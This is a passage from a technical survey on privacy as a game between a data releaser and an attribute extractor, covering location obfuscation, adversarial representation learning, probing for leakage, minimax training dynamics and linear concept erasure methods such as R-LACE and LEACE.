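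Shokri also gave the extractor better information than the learner had planned for, such as where a person lives and works. The extractor's error fell under both kinds of rule, but by less under the differentially private one, so that rule's extra loss of utility did bring some benefit. The size of the gap in utility loss between the two rules may partly depend on how the experiment measures that loss. It treats reporting a cell 10 km away as no worse than reporting the one next door, which suits a person telling friends where they are but not someone looking for a nearby restaurant.

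### When the game is zero-sum

This game is not zero-sum, because the learner tries to minimise its loss of utility while the extractor tries to minimise its error. Shokri contrasts it with a zero-sum version from 2012, in which the learner maximises the extractor's error subject to a cap on the loss of utility.

Minimizing cost at a given error and maximizing error at a given cost trace the same tradeoff curve, at least until the curve goes flat, so the choice between them matters less than it may seem. In the home-and-clinic example, the curve is a straight line from zero to 0.2, and both versions of the game give this line.

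In the zero-sum version, the learner does no worse by revealing its release rule. This follows from the minimax theorem, which applies because the extractor's expected error is linear in p when q is fixed and linear in q when p is fixed, and both players choose from compact convex sets. In the two-secret example, if the utility loss may be at most 0.1, the learner can move first and still guarantee an error of at least 0.1. An extractor that moved first could keep its error to at most 0.1 by taking reports at face value. Revealing the rule leaves the phone's owner protected because the extractor never sees the random draws.

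### Whole trajectories

Location is harder to hide when a phone reports every few minutes, because people can move only so far between reports. *Prolonging the Hide-and-Seek Game* (Theodorakopoulos, Shokri and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this on a 5 by 5 grid. The owner moves at most one square at a time, including diagonally, and the phone reports a random square from the 3 by 3 block around the true one. Suppose the owner moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3) and the phone reports (1, 1) and then (4, 4). Only the four squares with both coordinates at most 2 can produce the report (1, 1), so one step later both coordinates are at most 3. Since (4, 4) can come only from squares with both coordinates at least 3, the second report lets the extractor deduce that the owner is at (3, 3) and was at (2, 2) a step earlier.

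The remedy is to make the secret a sequence of locations and let the release rule depend on what the phone has already reported. The game has the same form, again with one extra variable for each observation. The learner solves a separate linear program in advance for each relevant history of reports, so the phone only has to look up the right probabilities and make a random draw.

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues tested this on day-long traces from 10 vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area, defining privacy as the probability that the extractor's guess is wrong. They first used the rule that is optimal for isolated reports. Vehicles had less privacy against an extractor that also used the previous report than against one that ignored it, except when the permitted noise was so heavy that the previous report no longer helped. With the rules designed for trajectories, privacy rose as the permitted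 loss of quality grew, but for most vehicles it then levelled off, at a lower level for more predictable vehicles. This plateau corresponds to the 0.2 ceiling in the two-secret example, and no other noise could have raised it because the rules are optimal.

Solving these games exactly can take a lot of computation. A program that chooses two reports to protect the current and next locations has up to M⁴ unknowns for M locations. That is about 280,000 for a vehicle that visits 23 places and 3.9 billion for all 250 cells of the San Francisco map. Leaving out impossible journeys makes both numbers much smaller.

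Hong and Duan (2023), in *Location Privacy Protection Game against Adversary through Multi-user Cooperative Obfuscation*, study people who share search results with one another and will accept results for places within a certain distance of where they are. The exact linear program grows faster than the number of possible locations, so for people along a road, Hong and Duan propose an approximate rule that misreports each location at random in one of two directions. The rule takes the same small amount of computation however many locations there are, and it provably achieves at least three-fifths of the best possible privacy. They also find that someone who already has a useful result from a neighbour should query the service anyway, since the extractor could infer from silence that this person is near an earlier query.

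### What carries over to trained models

The same ceiling on the extractor's error applies here. An extractor can always ignore the model, so no training method can push its error above what it would be using only what the extractor already knew. The lesson about trajectories also applies. If a hospital's model gives many noisy answers about the same patient, the hospital has to judge those answers together because the extractor will combine them.

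The linear program itself mostly does not carry over. It needs a complete list of the possible secrets, and with 300 cells it already has 90,000 unknown probabilities and, with differential privacy, about 27 million constraints. A 20-word letter written from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10⁶⁰ possible texts. An attribute such as HIV status has just two values, but the program also needs a variable for every observation the extractor might make, and a model's representation is a long vector of numbers. A capability is harder still, because there is no agreed list of secrets and no obvious distance between them. Also, the objective is linear in the probabilities that the program chooses, but not in the weights that someone training a network chooses.

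The prior is also a problem, because a hospital can estimate how common HIV is among its patients but can't know what a particular extractor has already found out about one of them. Shokri notes that no release rule guarantees any error by an extractor who learned the secret elsewhere.

Finally, the phone owner's protection depends on the extractor seeing the rule but not the outcome of the random draw. As with the two boxes, a learner that used its randomness during training loses this protection when it publishes the weights.

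### Visible and hidden choices

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) study a game in which the learner picks at random among several programs that process a secret. They examine how much it matters whether the extractor knows which program produced the output it reads (visible choice) or not (hidden choice).

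Suppose one program prints a secret bit and another prints the opposite bit. If the extractor can see which program the learner ran, it can work out the secret from the output. If the learner picks the program by tossing a fair coin and hides the result, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the extractor learns nothing. In general, when the choice is visible, the extractor's success is the average of its successes against the separate programs. When the choice is hidden, the extractor faces a probabilistic mixture of the programs, and Alvim and colleagues prove that its success never exceeds that average.

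Hidden choice is therefore an unusual game. The payoff is convex in the learner's probabilities, whereas ordinarily, as *Information Leakage Games* (2017) explains, the payoff of a mixed strategy is the average payoff of its pure strategies. The payoff is still linear in the extractor's probabilities, so the minimax theorem still holds when the players choose independently.

The extractor in these games also gets a move before the output appears, because it can choose an input to the program. What it knows at that point is a separate matter from what it knows when it reads the output. Alvim and colleagues work through an example with a balanced secret bit, two programs and two possible inputs. With one input, the programs give the extractor a 1/2 and a 1 chance of guessing the secret. With the other input, the chances are 1 and 2/3. The extractor's chance of success at equilibrium is then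 as follows:

| Order of moves | Visible choice | Hidden choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learner picks its program first | 1 | 5/7 |
| Both choose independently | 4/5 | 5/7 |
| Extractor picks its input first | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A published model belongs in the top left cell because its holder knows which model it has, both when choosing an input and when reading the output. A provider that draws a new model for each query without revealing which belongs in the right-hand column. But hiding the choice doesn't always matter more than the order of moves. In the table, a visible choice after the extractor's move is better for the learner than a hidden choice before it, though Alvim and colleagues show that a slight change to one program reverses this ranking.

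They also apply the theory to a program that checks passwords bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. Stopping early saves time, but the running time reveals how far the check got. With three-bit passwords and a particular uneven prior, an extractor that makes no test guesses the password with probability 0.44. If it knows the order in which the program compares the bits, one well-chosen test raises this probability to 0.93, whichever of the six orders the program uses. Choosing the order at random and hiding it limits the probability to 0.66.

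The usual defence is to compare every bit each time, so the extractor learns nothing from the timing. That also limits the extractor to 0.66, which it reaches by testing the most likely password and using only the yes-or-no answer. The random order therefore gives the same worst-case protection here, and when passwords are evenly distributed it needs 1.75 comparisons on average instead of 3.

### Learning the release rule from data

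A learner without a prior or a manageable list of secrets can try to learn a good release rule from examples. *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called generative adversarial privacy. Each record has an input X and a sensitive attribute A, and the learner releases an altered version Z of the input. In this zero-sum form of the game, the learner tries to minimise the best extractor's success at inferring A from Z, while keeping the average distortion between Z and X at or below a limit D.

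How the learner scores the extractor determines which measure of leakage it controls. The learner minimises the extractor's accuracy if it counts right and wrong guesses, and the mutual information between A and Z if it uses logarithmic loss.

When X, A and Z are single bits with a known distribution, Huang and colleagues reduce the accuracy game to a linear program, using one extra variable per output as Shokri does. They also give a formula for a learner that sees only X. If A is X flipped with probability r < 1/2, the extractor's best accuracy is (1 − 2r)(1 − D) + r for D up to the probability of the rarer value of X. More distortion than that does not lower the accuracy further. Setting r = 0 recovers the example of the home and the clinic.

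A learner does better if its rule can also use A. Suppose X is balanced and r = 1/4. Without distortion, the extractor is right 75 percent of the time. A learner that sees only X has to change half the bits to bring this down to 50 percent. A learner that sees both X and A can change only bits that agree with A, so it needs to change only a quarter of all the bits.

When the distribution is unknown, Huang and colleagues replace both players with neural networks that train in turns. The extractor's network trains for a while on the current releases, then the learner's network adjusts its rule to make the extractor's predictions worse. A penalty keeps the distortion near its limit. The extractor trains on logarithmic loss because a count of correct guesses has no useful gradient.

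Huang and colleagues used artificial data simple enough that they could compute the optimal rule and compare the learned rules with it. They tested each learned rule against the best possible extractor, which knew the true distribution and the rule, and not only against the network from training. For single bits, the extractor's accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of the optimum.

They then drew X from a normal distribution centred on 3 or −3, depending on A, and let the learned rule shift each group and add noise. With equal groups, the learned rule did almost as well as the best rule of this form. At a limit of D = 5, the extractor was right 76.4 percent of the time against the learned rule and 76.0 percent against the best one. At D = 9, the learner moved both groups to the middle, where they coincided, so the extractor could do no better than chance.

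Training did less well when one group contained three-quarters of the records. At D = 3, the extractor was right 92.1 percent of the time, while the best rule would have held it to 86.5 percent. The learned rule for D = 2 had already held it to 92.7 percent, so allowing 50 percent more distortion lowered the extractor's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues show that even a simpler version of this problem is not convex, and training may well have stopped at a poor local solution. It fell short even though the learner's rule had only four adjustable numbers, and the shortfall was detectable only because the optimum was known.

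Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, use the same kind of game to produce representations for tasks not specified in advance. They report that the representations hide several sensitive attributes and still support accurate predictions on multiple tasks. For rich data such as images, though, the learner's training usually can't be checked against an exact solution, and a low score for the extractor may only mean that the extractor was weak.

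## Training a model against a simulated extractor

The two competing networks that Huang and colleagues trained are an example of adversarial representation learning. The learner can't list the secrets or compute the extractor's best response, so it trains a network to play the extractor and adjusts its own model until that network does badly. Researchers call this simulated extractor the adversary, which distinguishes it from the real extractor, who arrives after training.

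### The training loop

Suppose the hospital wants to send an outside company a vector Z for each patient. The company should be able to predict from Z whether the patient will be readmitted (Y), but not whether the patient has HIV (A). The hospital trains three networks. An encoder f turns a patient's file X into Z, a predictor g estimates the probability of readmission from Z, and an adversary h estimates the probability of HIV from Z. If L_Y and L_A are the average logarithmic losses of the predictor and the adversary, the objective is

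min_{f,g} max_h [ L_Y(f, g) − λ L_A(f, h) ],

where λ is the weight on hiding A. The adversary affects only the second term, so it maximises the whole expression by making its own loss small. The encoder tries to make that loss large without spoiling the predictions of readmission.

Training repeats four steps on small random batches of files:

1. The encoder computes Z for each file, and the other two networks output their probabilities.
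2. The predictor's weights move slightly in the direction that lowers L_Y.
3. The adversary's weights move slightly in the direction that lowers L_A.
4. The encoder's weights move slightly in the direction that lowers L_Y − λL_A.

At the end, the hospital throws the adversary away and keeps the encoder.

The gradient reversal layer lets ordinary training software do all this in one pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) places it between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z through unchanged when the software computes outputs, but multiplies the gradients of the adversary's loss by −λ on their way back to the encoder. The adversary therefore gets the usual gradient and improves, while the encoder gets the reversed one and changes Z to make the adversary worse. The software runs as if it were minimising a single loss, but no single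 function has these gradients, so the usual reasons for expecting training to converge don't apply.

### From domain adaptation to privacy

Edwards and Storkey trace the adversarial idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 trained the parts of a representation to be unpredictable from one another. Gradient reversal came from a different problem. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a classifier trained on labelled reviews of one kind of product, such as books, to work on unlabelled reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. Their adversary tries to predict from Z which kind of product a review is about. If it can't, a rule learned on book reviews is more likely to work on reviews of other products. Across twelve pairs of Amazon product categories, the method's accuracy ranged from 1.4 percentage points below an ordinary network's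 to 2.2 points above it, and a statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that the adversarial method was better.

Success at domain adaptation is weak evidence that the method can hide sensitive information. A faint trace of the product category in Z does little harm in domain adaptation, but even a faint trace of HIV status is a leak.

Edwards and Storkey applied the method to fairness and privacy in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). They added a third term to the objective, which rewards the encoder if another network can reconstruct the input X from the representation Z. This keeps Z useful for tasks not yet chosen. They also trained a network to remove surnames printed over photographs of faces, using photographs with text and photographs without it, but never both versions of the same photograph.

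Edwards and Storkey acknowledge that training the adversary to its global optimum each time the encoder changes is unrealistic. Instead, they alternate single training steps between the two, with no proof that this converges. The adversary also has to be neither too strong nor too weak. When it is nearly certain of the right answer, a small change in Z barely affects its output, so the encoder gets almost no gradient. When it is inaccurate, the gradient is uninformative. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90 percent and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60 percent, which sometimes helped.

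The objective in Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, deals with the extractor's best response explicitly. The learner chooses a filter u to solve

min_u [ max_v −f_priv(u, v) + ρ min_w f_util(u, w) ],

where f_priv is the loss of an adversary with weights v, f_util is the loss of an honest analyst with weights w, and ρ is the weight on usefulness. Hamm's algorithm builds on a theorem by John Danskin, which in its simplest form says that the gradient of a worst case is the gradient at the worst-case adversary, provided there is only one. The learner's step is therefore only sure to point the right way if the adversary has found its best response.

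Hamm trains the filter on public data, and people then apply it to their own data before sharing it. In tests on facial expressions, emotional speech and body movements, the filter reduced an adversary's ability to identify people to nearly chance while leaving the data almost as useful. Differentially private noise alone prevented identification only when it was heavy enough to ruin the data. But Hamm's guarantee covers only the chosen inference task and a chosen family of adversaries, and it holds only on average. Hamm adds that filtered data may become unsafe if people later come to regard another attribute as sensitive.

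### What the encoder should aim for

Reversing the adversary's gradient trains the encoder to lower the probability that the adversary gives to the right answer. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, argue that this is a poor target. Suppose an attribute has three possible values and the first is correct. An adversary that outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 has the same loss as one that outputs 0.33 for each, although the first output is more informative. The problem is worse when the attribute has only two values, such as HIV status. If the adversary gives the correct status a probability of 1 percent for every patient, its loss is high and the encoder appears to have hidden the attribute, but an extractor could recover every patient's status by reversing the adversary's answers.

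Roy and Boddeti instead have the encoder maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which pushes the adversary's probabilities towards equality. The adversary still minimises its logarithmic loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Computing this entropy doesn't require the true value of A, so the encoder can also learn from files where A is missing.

The change matters only while the adversary falls short of its best response, which is to output the true probabilities of A given Z. At that point, its average loss and the average entropy of its output both equal H(A|Z), so the two encoders have the same goal. Equal probabilities are the right target only for a balanced attribute. If 1 percent of patients have HIV and Z contains no information about which ones, the best adversary outputs 1 percent for every patient, and an output of 50 percent would be wrong.

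Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, choose the adversary's objective according to the harm they want to prevent. For demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, they reward the adversary for its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The maximum of this difference is the advantage defined earlier. Suppose the company's classifier predicts readmission for 60 percent of patients with HIV and 40 percent of the others. An adversary could reuse those predictions as guesses about HIV and score 0.2. The best adversary must do at least as well, so its advantage is an upper bound on the disparity of any classifier built from Z.

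Equalised odds instead requires the classifier's error rates to be the same in both groups. For this standard, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary Y, and add its scores among patients who were readmitted to its scores among those who were not. By a similar argument, the best adversary's total bounds the disparity in error rates. They score each group separately because ordinary logarithmic loss can train the adversary toward the wrong goal when one group is much larger than the other.

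The experiment used the records of more than 60,000 patients, and the encoder was trained to hide whether each patient was over 70. Ordinary classifiers then used the representations to predict ten medical conditions that had not been used to train the encoder. Compared with four alternatives, the adversarial representation gave the smallest gap in error rates between the two age groups on seven of the ten conditions.

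Madras and colleagues also trained a separate network to recover the age group. It was right 76.1 percent of the time on the adversarially trained representation and between 78.4 and 78.7 percent on the other learned representations. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 74 percent of the time, so the adversarial method removed more than half of the gain over that base rate. Equalised odds may have permitted some of the remaining gain, because it allows Z to reveal as much about age as Y does.

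### The game with unlimited players

The game becomes much simpler if the predictor and the adversary can be any functions at all. For a fixed Z, the adversary's average loss is H(A|Z) plus a term that measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. That term (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero when the adversary outputs the true probabilities. An unlimited adversary therefore has loss H(A|Z), and by the same argument an unlimited predictor has loss H(Y|Z). Zhao and colleagues substitute these values into the objective, which leaves the encoder as the only player:

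min_f [ H(Y|Z) − λ H(A|Z) ].

H(Y) and H(A) don't depend on the encoder, so this is the same as maximising I(Y; Z) − λ I(A; Z). The learner will therefore give up as much as λ bits of information about readmission to remove one bit about HIV.

If each file contains Y and A as two independent coin tosses, the encoder can keep Y and drop A without hurting task performance. If Y and A are the same bit, the objective becomes (1 − λ)H(A|Z). The learner then reveals everything when λ is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every encoding scores the same, so no value of λ makes an intermediate point the best choice. Adjusting leakage through λ may therefore be all or nothing, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as flexible. To reach an intermediate point on the tradeoff curve, the learner may have to limit leakage instead of penalizing it. When Y and A are partly dependent,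 lower bounds on task error show how much usefulness the learner must give up.

The minimum error of H/(2 log₂(6/H)) that Zhao and colleagues guarantee, described earlier, applies at this equilibrium. With H = H(A|Z) = 0.9 bits, it is 0.16.

For a binary attribute, a standard result called Fano's inequality promises twice as much. Let e be the extractor's error probability. Anyone who knew the extractor's guess and whether it was wrong could work out A. The remaining uncertainty about A therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong:

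H(A|Z) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If H(A|Z) = 0.9, the extractor's error rate e must be at least 0.32. No better general bound is possible, because if Z is a copy of a balanced bit A flipped with probability 0.32, the entropy and error are almost exactly these values. When Z reveals nothing about a balanced attribute, H is 1 bit and the extractor must be wrong half the time, but the formula from Zhao and colleagues guarantees an error rate of only 0.19.

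A loose bound is safe because it only understates the protection. A more serious problem is that the learner doesn't know H(A|Z). It can measure the loss of the adversary it has trained, which equals H(A|Z) plus the adversary's shortfall from its best response. This loss is an upper bound on H(A|Z), but the guarantee requires a lower bound. If the adversary does no better than tossing a coin, its loss is 1 bit, which can happen whether Z reveals nothing about A or reveals A completely. The fairness bounds have the same weakness because they hold for the best adversary, whose advantage may be much larger than that of the learner's own adversary.

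### A fresh extractor

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured how misleading the adversary's score can be. They removed the emoji from 166,000 tweets and trained a small recurrent network to predict whether the missing emoji were positive or negative. The attribute to hide was the race of each tweet's writer, which had been inferred from location and dialect in an existing dataset. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time.

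When the encoder was not trained to hide race, an extractor could predict it from the representation with 64.5 percent accuracy. With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 percent and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0 percent, which looks like complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network on its representations. This network had the same architecture and the same training and test data as the adversary, but it reached 56.0 percent. In a further test with 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, accuracy was 59.7 percent.

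The extractor's advantage was 0.29 without adversarial training and 0.12 with it, or 0.19 on the unseen tweets. The method removed some information, but the adversary's near-chance score made the removal look complete. The extractor's accuracy of 56.0 percent on 10,000 test tweets is about twelve standard errors above 50 percent, so chance can't explain the gap. On three other combinations of task and attribute, fresh extractors reached accuracies between 57.3 and 63.1 percent, again with the adversary near chance.

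The information was present even in the tweets the adversary had trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained extractors on 90 percent of those tweets and tested them on the other 10 percent, and their accuracy was between 58.1 and 64.3 percent. This counts against the explanation that the encoder and the adversary had cleaned the training tweets without learning anything general. Rare words may account for part of the remaining information. Tweets that nearly all the extractors classified correctly contained rarer words than the others, and the encoder had few chances to adjust how it handled those words.

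They also tried to strengthen the adversary:

- Larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, helped to hide gender and age but didn't help with race in the emoji task.
- A heavier weight λ helped in some cases. At λ = 5 the encoder could no longer learn the emoji task at all.
- Two adversaries trained at once gave a fresh extractor 57.4 percent, slightly worse than one. Five reduced it to 54.8 percent. With ten, the main task failed to train.
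- Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start and adding layers brought no further improvement.

No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed the attribute completely. In a harder version of the emoji task, where race was correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries increased the leak. A fresh extractor identified race correctly 60.6 percent of the time when the model was trained against the standard adversary, and between 63.8 and 69.4 percent when it was trained against larger ones.

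These experiments used small networks, but the gap between a learner's own check and a fresh extractor also appears in language models. In 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders on unlearned language models and recovered answers that the models no longer gave. However, those learners had targeted the models' outputs, not an adversary that reads the hidden states.

### Attributes the task never asked for

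Part of the difficulty is that networks learn far more than their task requires, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) call overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained models on seven datasets, then gave an extractor query access to each encoder and half as many labelled examples as the training data contained. The extractor had the same architecture as the adversary used in training. The table gives accuracies in percent.

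| Task and hidden attribute | Guessing the commonest value | Extractor, no hiding | Extractor, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mortality index; age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 84.3, 80.2 |
| Gender from a face; race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 90.4, 90.2 |
| Gender from a face; identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 98.8, 97.9 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene; type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 91.4, 90.8 |
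| Age from a tweet; author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 76.2, 58.0 |
| Score of a review; author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 57.8, 56.8 |
| Identity from a photo; whether two faces share a photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 77.3, 52.0 |

The results of adversarial training vary widely. It hid most of the information about the type of scene with almost no loss of task accuracy, but it hid almost none of the information about patients' ages and still lowered task accuracy by four points. These figures may understate how much information leaks, because a more elaborate extractor with the same data and access predicted race with 59.4 percent accuracy after adversarial training, close to the 62.2 percent it reached when nothing was done to hide race.

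Increasing the weight on hiding didn't solve the problem. For race and review authorship, it made the extractor more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that this may have happened because the adversary came to dominate training.

In another experiment, they trained a gender classifier on faces of a single race and then tested whether its representation revealed the race of new faces. Race could be predicted with 60.8 to 62.0 percent accuracy, depending on which race was used for training. An ordinary adversary could not have prevented this leak, because it can't learn to tell races apart when the training data contains only one.

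Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks and that hiding an attribute can't prevent it. But in one of their tests, penalising an estimate of mutual information instead of training an adversary reduced the extractor's accuracy on scene type to 2.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for guessing. Task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Their evidence shows that both methods often fail, but it doesn't rule out that some method could succeed.

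### Cycles and local equilibria

In the earlier example of sin(x + y), whoever moves second gets its way. The minimax value, with the learner committing first, is 1, and the maximin value, with the extractor committing first, is −1. A simulated extractor that commits first can therefore look beaten even though an extractor that moves second would win. As Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022) point out in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, a pure Nash equilibrium requires the minimax and maximin values to be equal.

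In alternating training, each player responds to the other's latest move, and the recorded payoff can be anywhere between the two values. If training stops just after the learner's move, the recorded payoff may be −1. But the extractor gets to reply after the learner releases its model, and the payoff then becomes 1.

Since global solutions are hard to find, Jin and colleagues define a local version that respects the order of play. A pair (θ*, a*) is a local minimax point if, for every small enough distance δ,

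f(θ*, a) ≤ f(θ*, a*) ≤ max_{a′} f(θ, a′)

for all θ and a within δ of θ* and a*. The maximum on the right is over replies a′ within h(δ) of a*, where h(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. The left inequality means that the extractor can't gain by a small change. The right one means that the learner can't gain by a small change once the extractor has made a small adjustment in reply.

One of their examples is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², which has a local minimax point at (0, 0) that is not a Nash equilibrium, even locally. If the extractor stays at y = 0, the learner can lower the payoff from 0 to −x² by moving. But the extractor can reply with y = 2.5x, which raises the payoff to 5.25x², so the learner does better by staying at x = 0.

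Whether training finds this point depends on how fast each player learns. Suppose both players continuously follow their own gradients and the extractor moves γ times as fast as the learner. Then x changes at the rate (2x − 5y)/γ and y at the rate 5x − 2y. The players converge to (0, 0) when γ is greater than 1, circle it forever when γ equals 1, and move away from it when γ is less than 1. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as γ grows without limit, the points where training can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. For any fixed γ, there are games where training settles somewhere else.

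A local minimax point is degenerate when the payoff is flat in some direction of the extractor's choice. Zhang and colleagues find that gradient methods often fail to converge to such points. This matters in practice because a network with more weights than it needs usually has many flat directions. Local minimax points may also not exist, and the global solution may not be a local minimax point.

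*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that h(δ) is at most a fixed multiple of δ, which makes these points easier to recognise. The extractor then never has to move disproportionately far to punish a small deviation. The example above meets the condition because the extractor's reply is 2.5 times as large as the learner's move.

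Even an exact local minimax point protects the learner only against small changes to the extractor used in training. A new extractor starts from different random weights and can end up far from that one, so the protection may not hold.

### What stronger adversaries and fresh probes can repair

Training the adversary for several steps after each encoder step addresses the problem of cycles. Jin and colleagues show that if the adversary always gets within ε of the best possible payoff, a learner that follows the gradient approaches a point where small changes no longer reduce its worst-case loss, up to an error that depends on ε. But finding the best response is NP-hard in general, so the learner usually can't tell how large ε is. The point it reaches may also be a poor local solution. And an adversary that gets too far ahead of the encoder brings back the weak gradients that Edwards and Storkey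 described.

Another problem is that the extractor may be able to compute functions that the adversary can't, which a larger adversary addresses. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) combines a method for stabilising the contest with one for building up the encoder in stages. The combination improved on the earlier approach, but the paper warns that a strong extractor may still recover what a weak adversary missed, and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the fresh extractor had the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary's lack of capacity can't fully explain the extractor's success.

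Training against several adversaries makes the result depend less on any one adversary's starting point. The adversaries still don't cover the whole space of extractors, and adding more losses makes the main task harder to learn.

Training a fresh extractor on the finished model, often called probing, doesn't improve the model, but it measures leakage much better than the extractor used during training. The encoder is now fixed, so the probe faces an ordinary learning problem. If the probe beats the base rate on new data, the leak is real, but a failure applies only to the kind of probe the learner tried and the data it had. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier evaluation of the same kind of defence, which had probed with logistic regression, a simpler model than the adversary used in training.

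A learner can also make a probe unreliable by using it to choose between models. If the hospital trains twenty encoders and releases the one with the lowest probe score, it has in effect trained against the probe, and that encoder's score will tend to be too low. The hospital needs another probe for the final check, preferably with a different architecture and data from patients that neither the encoder nor the earlier probes have seen. A learner can be sure that an adversary has found its best response only by restricting extractors to a class for which it can compute that response exactly, such as linear predictors and some kernel methods, which have closed-form solutions.

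## Erasure that is guaranteed against a limited class of extractors

A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation Z by a weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total. A learner that faces only linear extractors can compute their best response to any representation, so it can choose a representation from which they can't recover the targeted information. Editing a finished representation in this way is called concept erasure. Unlike adversarial training, it leaves the model that produced the representation unchanged.

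### The linear game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, start from a fixed set of vectors z₁, …, z_N with known attribute values a₁, …, a_N. The learner picks a projection P that flattens k of the representation's dimensions, and the extractor picks a list of weights θ. With ℓ as the extractor's loss, the game is

min_θ max_P Σ_n ℓ(a_n, θᵀPz_n).

The learner wants the smallest k that works, because each flattened dimension may also contain something useful.

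If the loss is squared error, the game has a closed-form solution. The learner projects out one direction, the covariance between Z and A. The extractor then does best by ignoring Z, and its loss is the variance of A. An extractor that ignores Z has the same loss under every projection, so the learner can't gain by choosing a different one. This solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the order of play doesn't matter.

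For classification, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found no formula and proposed R-LACE, which lets P be any weighted average of projections and alternates gradient steps between the players. Logistic loss is convex in P as well as in θ, so the learner is maximising a convex function and the usual guarantees for convex-concave games don't apply, although they describe the relaxed game as convex-concave.

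R-LACE still worked well in tests. On GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones. After R-LACE flattened a single dimension, accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 50 percent. An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, flattens the direction it uses and repeats. After INLP had flattened 20 dimensions, accuracy was still above chance.

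They also tested R-LACE on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. It lowered a linear extractor's accuracy on gender from 99.3 to 52.5 percent, about the same as always guessing the larger group, while accuracy on the person's profession fell only from 79.1 to 78.9 percent. INLP needed to remove about 100 dimensions for similar protection, and accuracy on profession fell to 71.9 percent.

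### When the class means coincide

*LEACE* replaces the search with an exact condition. For every convex loss, the best linear predictor of A from Z does no better than a constant one if and only if the mean of Z is the same for every value of A.

Equal class averages are enough because, for a convex loss, replacing each vector with the average vector of its class can't increase a linear predictor's average loss (Jensen's inequality). If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every vector, so its original loss was no lower than that of some constant predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, a constant predictor can lower its logarithmic loss by putting a small weight on the difference.

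The condition is easy to check because it is the same as zero covariance. If A_j is 1 when A = j and 0 otherwise, then

Cov(Z_i, A_j) = P(A = j) · (E[Z_i | A = j] − E[Z_i]).

A binary attribute has only two class averages, so removing the direction along which they differ is enough to make them equal. This explains why R-LACE could succeed by removing only one dimension.

Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE finds the one that changes the vectors least. Let μ be the mean of Z, Σ its covariance matrix and Σ_ZA its covariance with the attribute. The edit is

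r(z) = z − W⁺ΠW(z − μ),

where W = (Σ^{1/2})⁺, Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_ZA, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. The formula centres the vector and rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It then picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. This edit has the smallest mean squared change under every inner product at once, so the learner doesn't have to decide which directions matter most.

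For a binary attribute and an invertible Σ, write σ for the covariance between Z and A. The formula becomes

r(z) = z − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ].

The numerator in the fraction is proportional to the best linear score for predicting A. Suppose Z has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.6, and only the first is correlated with HIV. An orthogonal projection would set the first number to zero, which is a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first number with 0.6 times the second, which is the best linear prediction of the first from information uncorrelated with HIV. The mean squared change is then 0.64.

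On BERT representations of biographies, LEACE reduced linear extractors to chance accuracy about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

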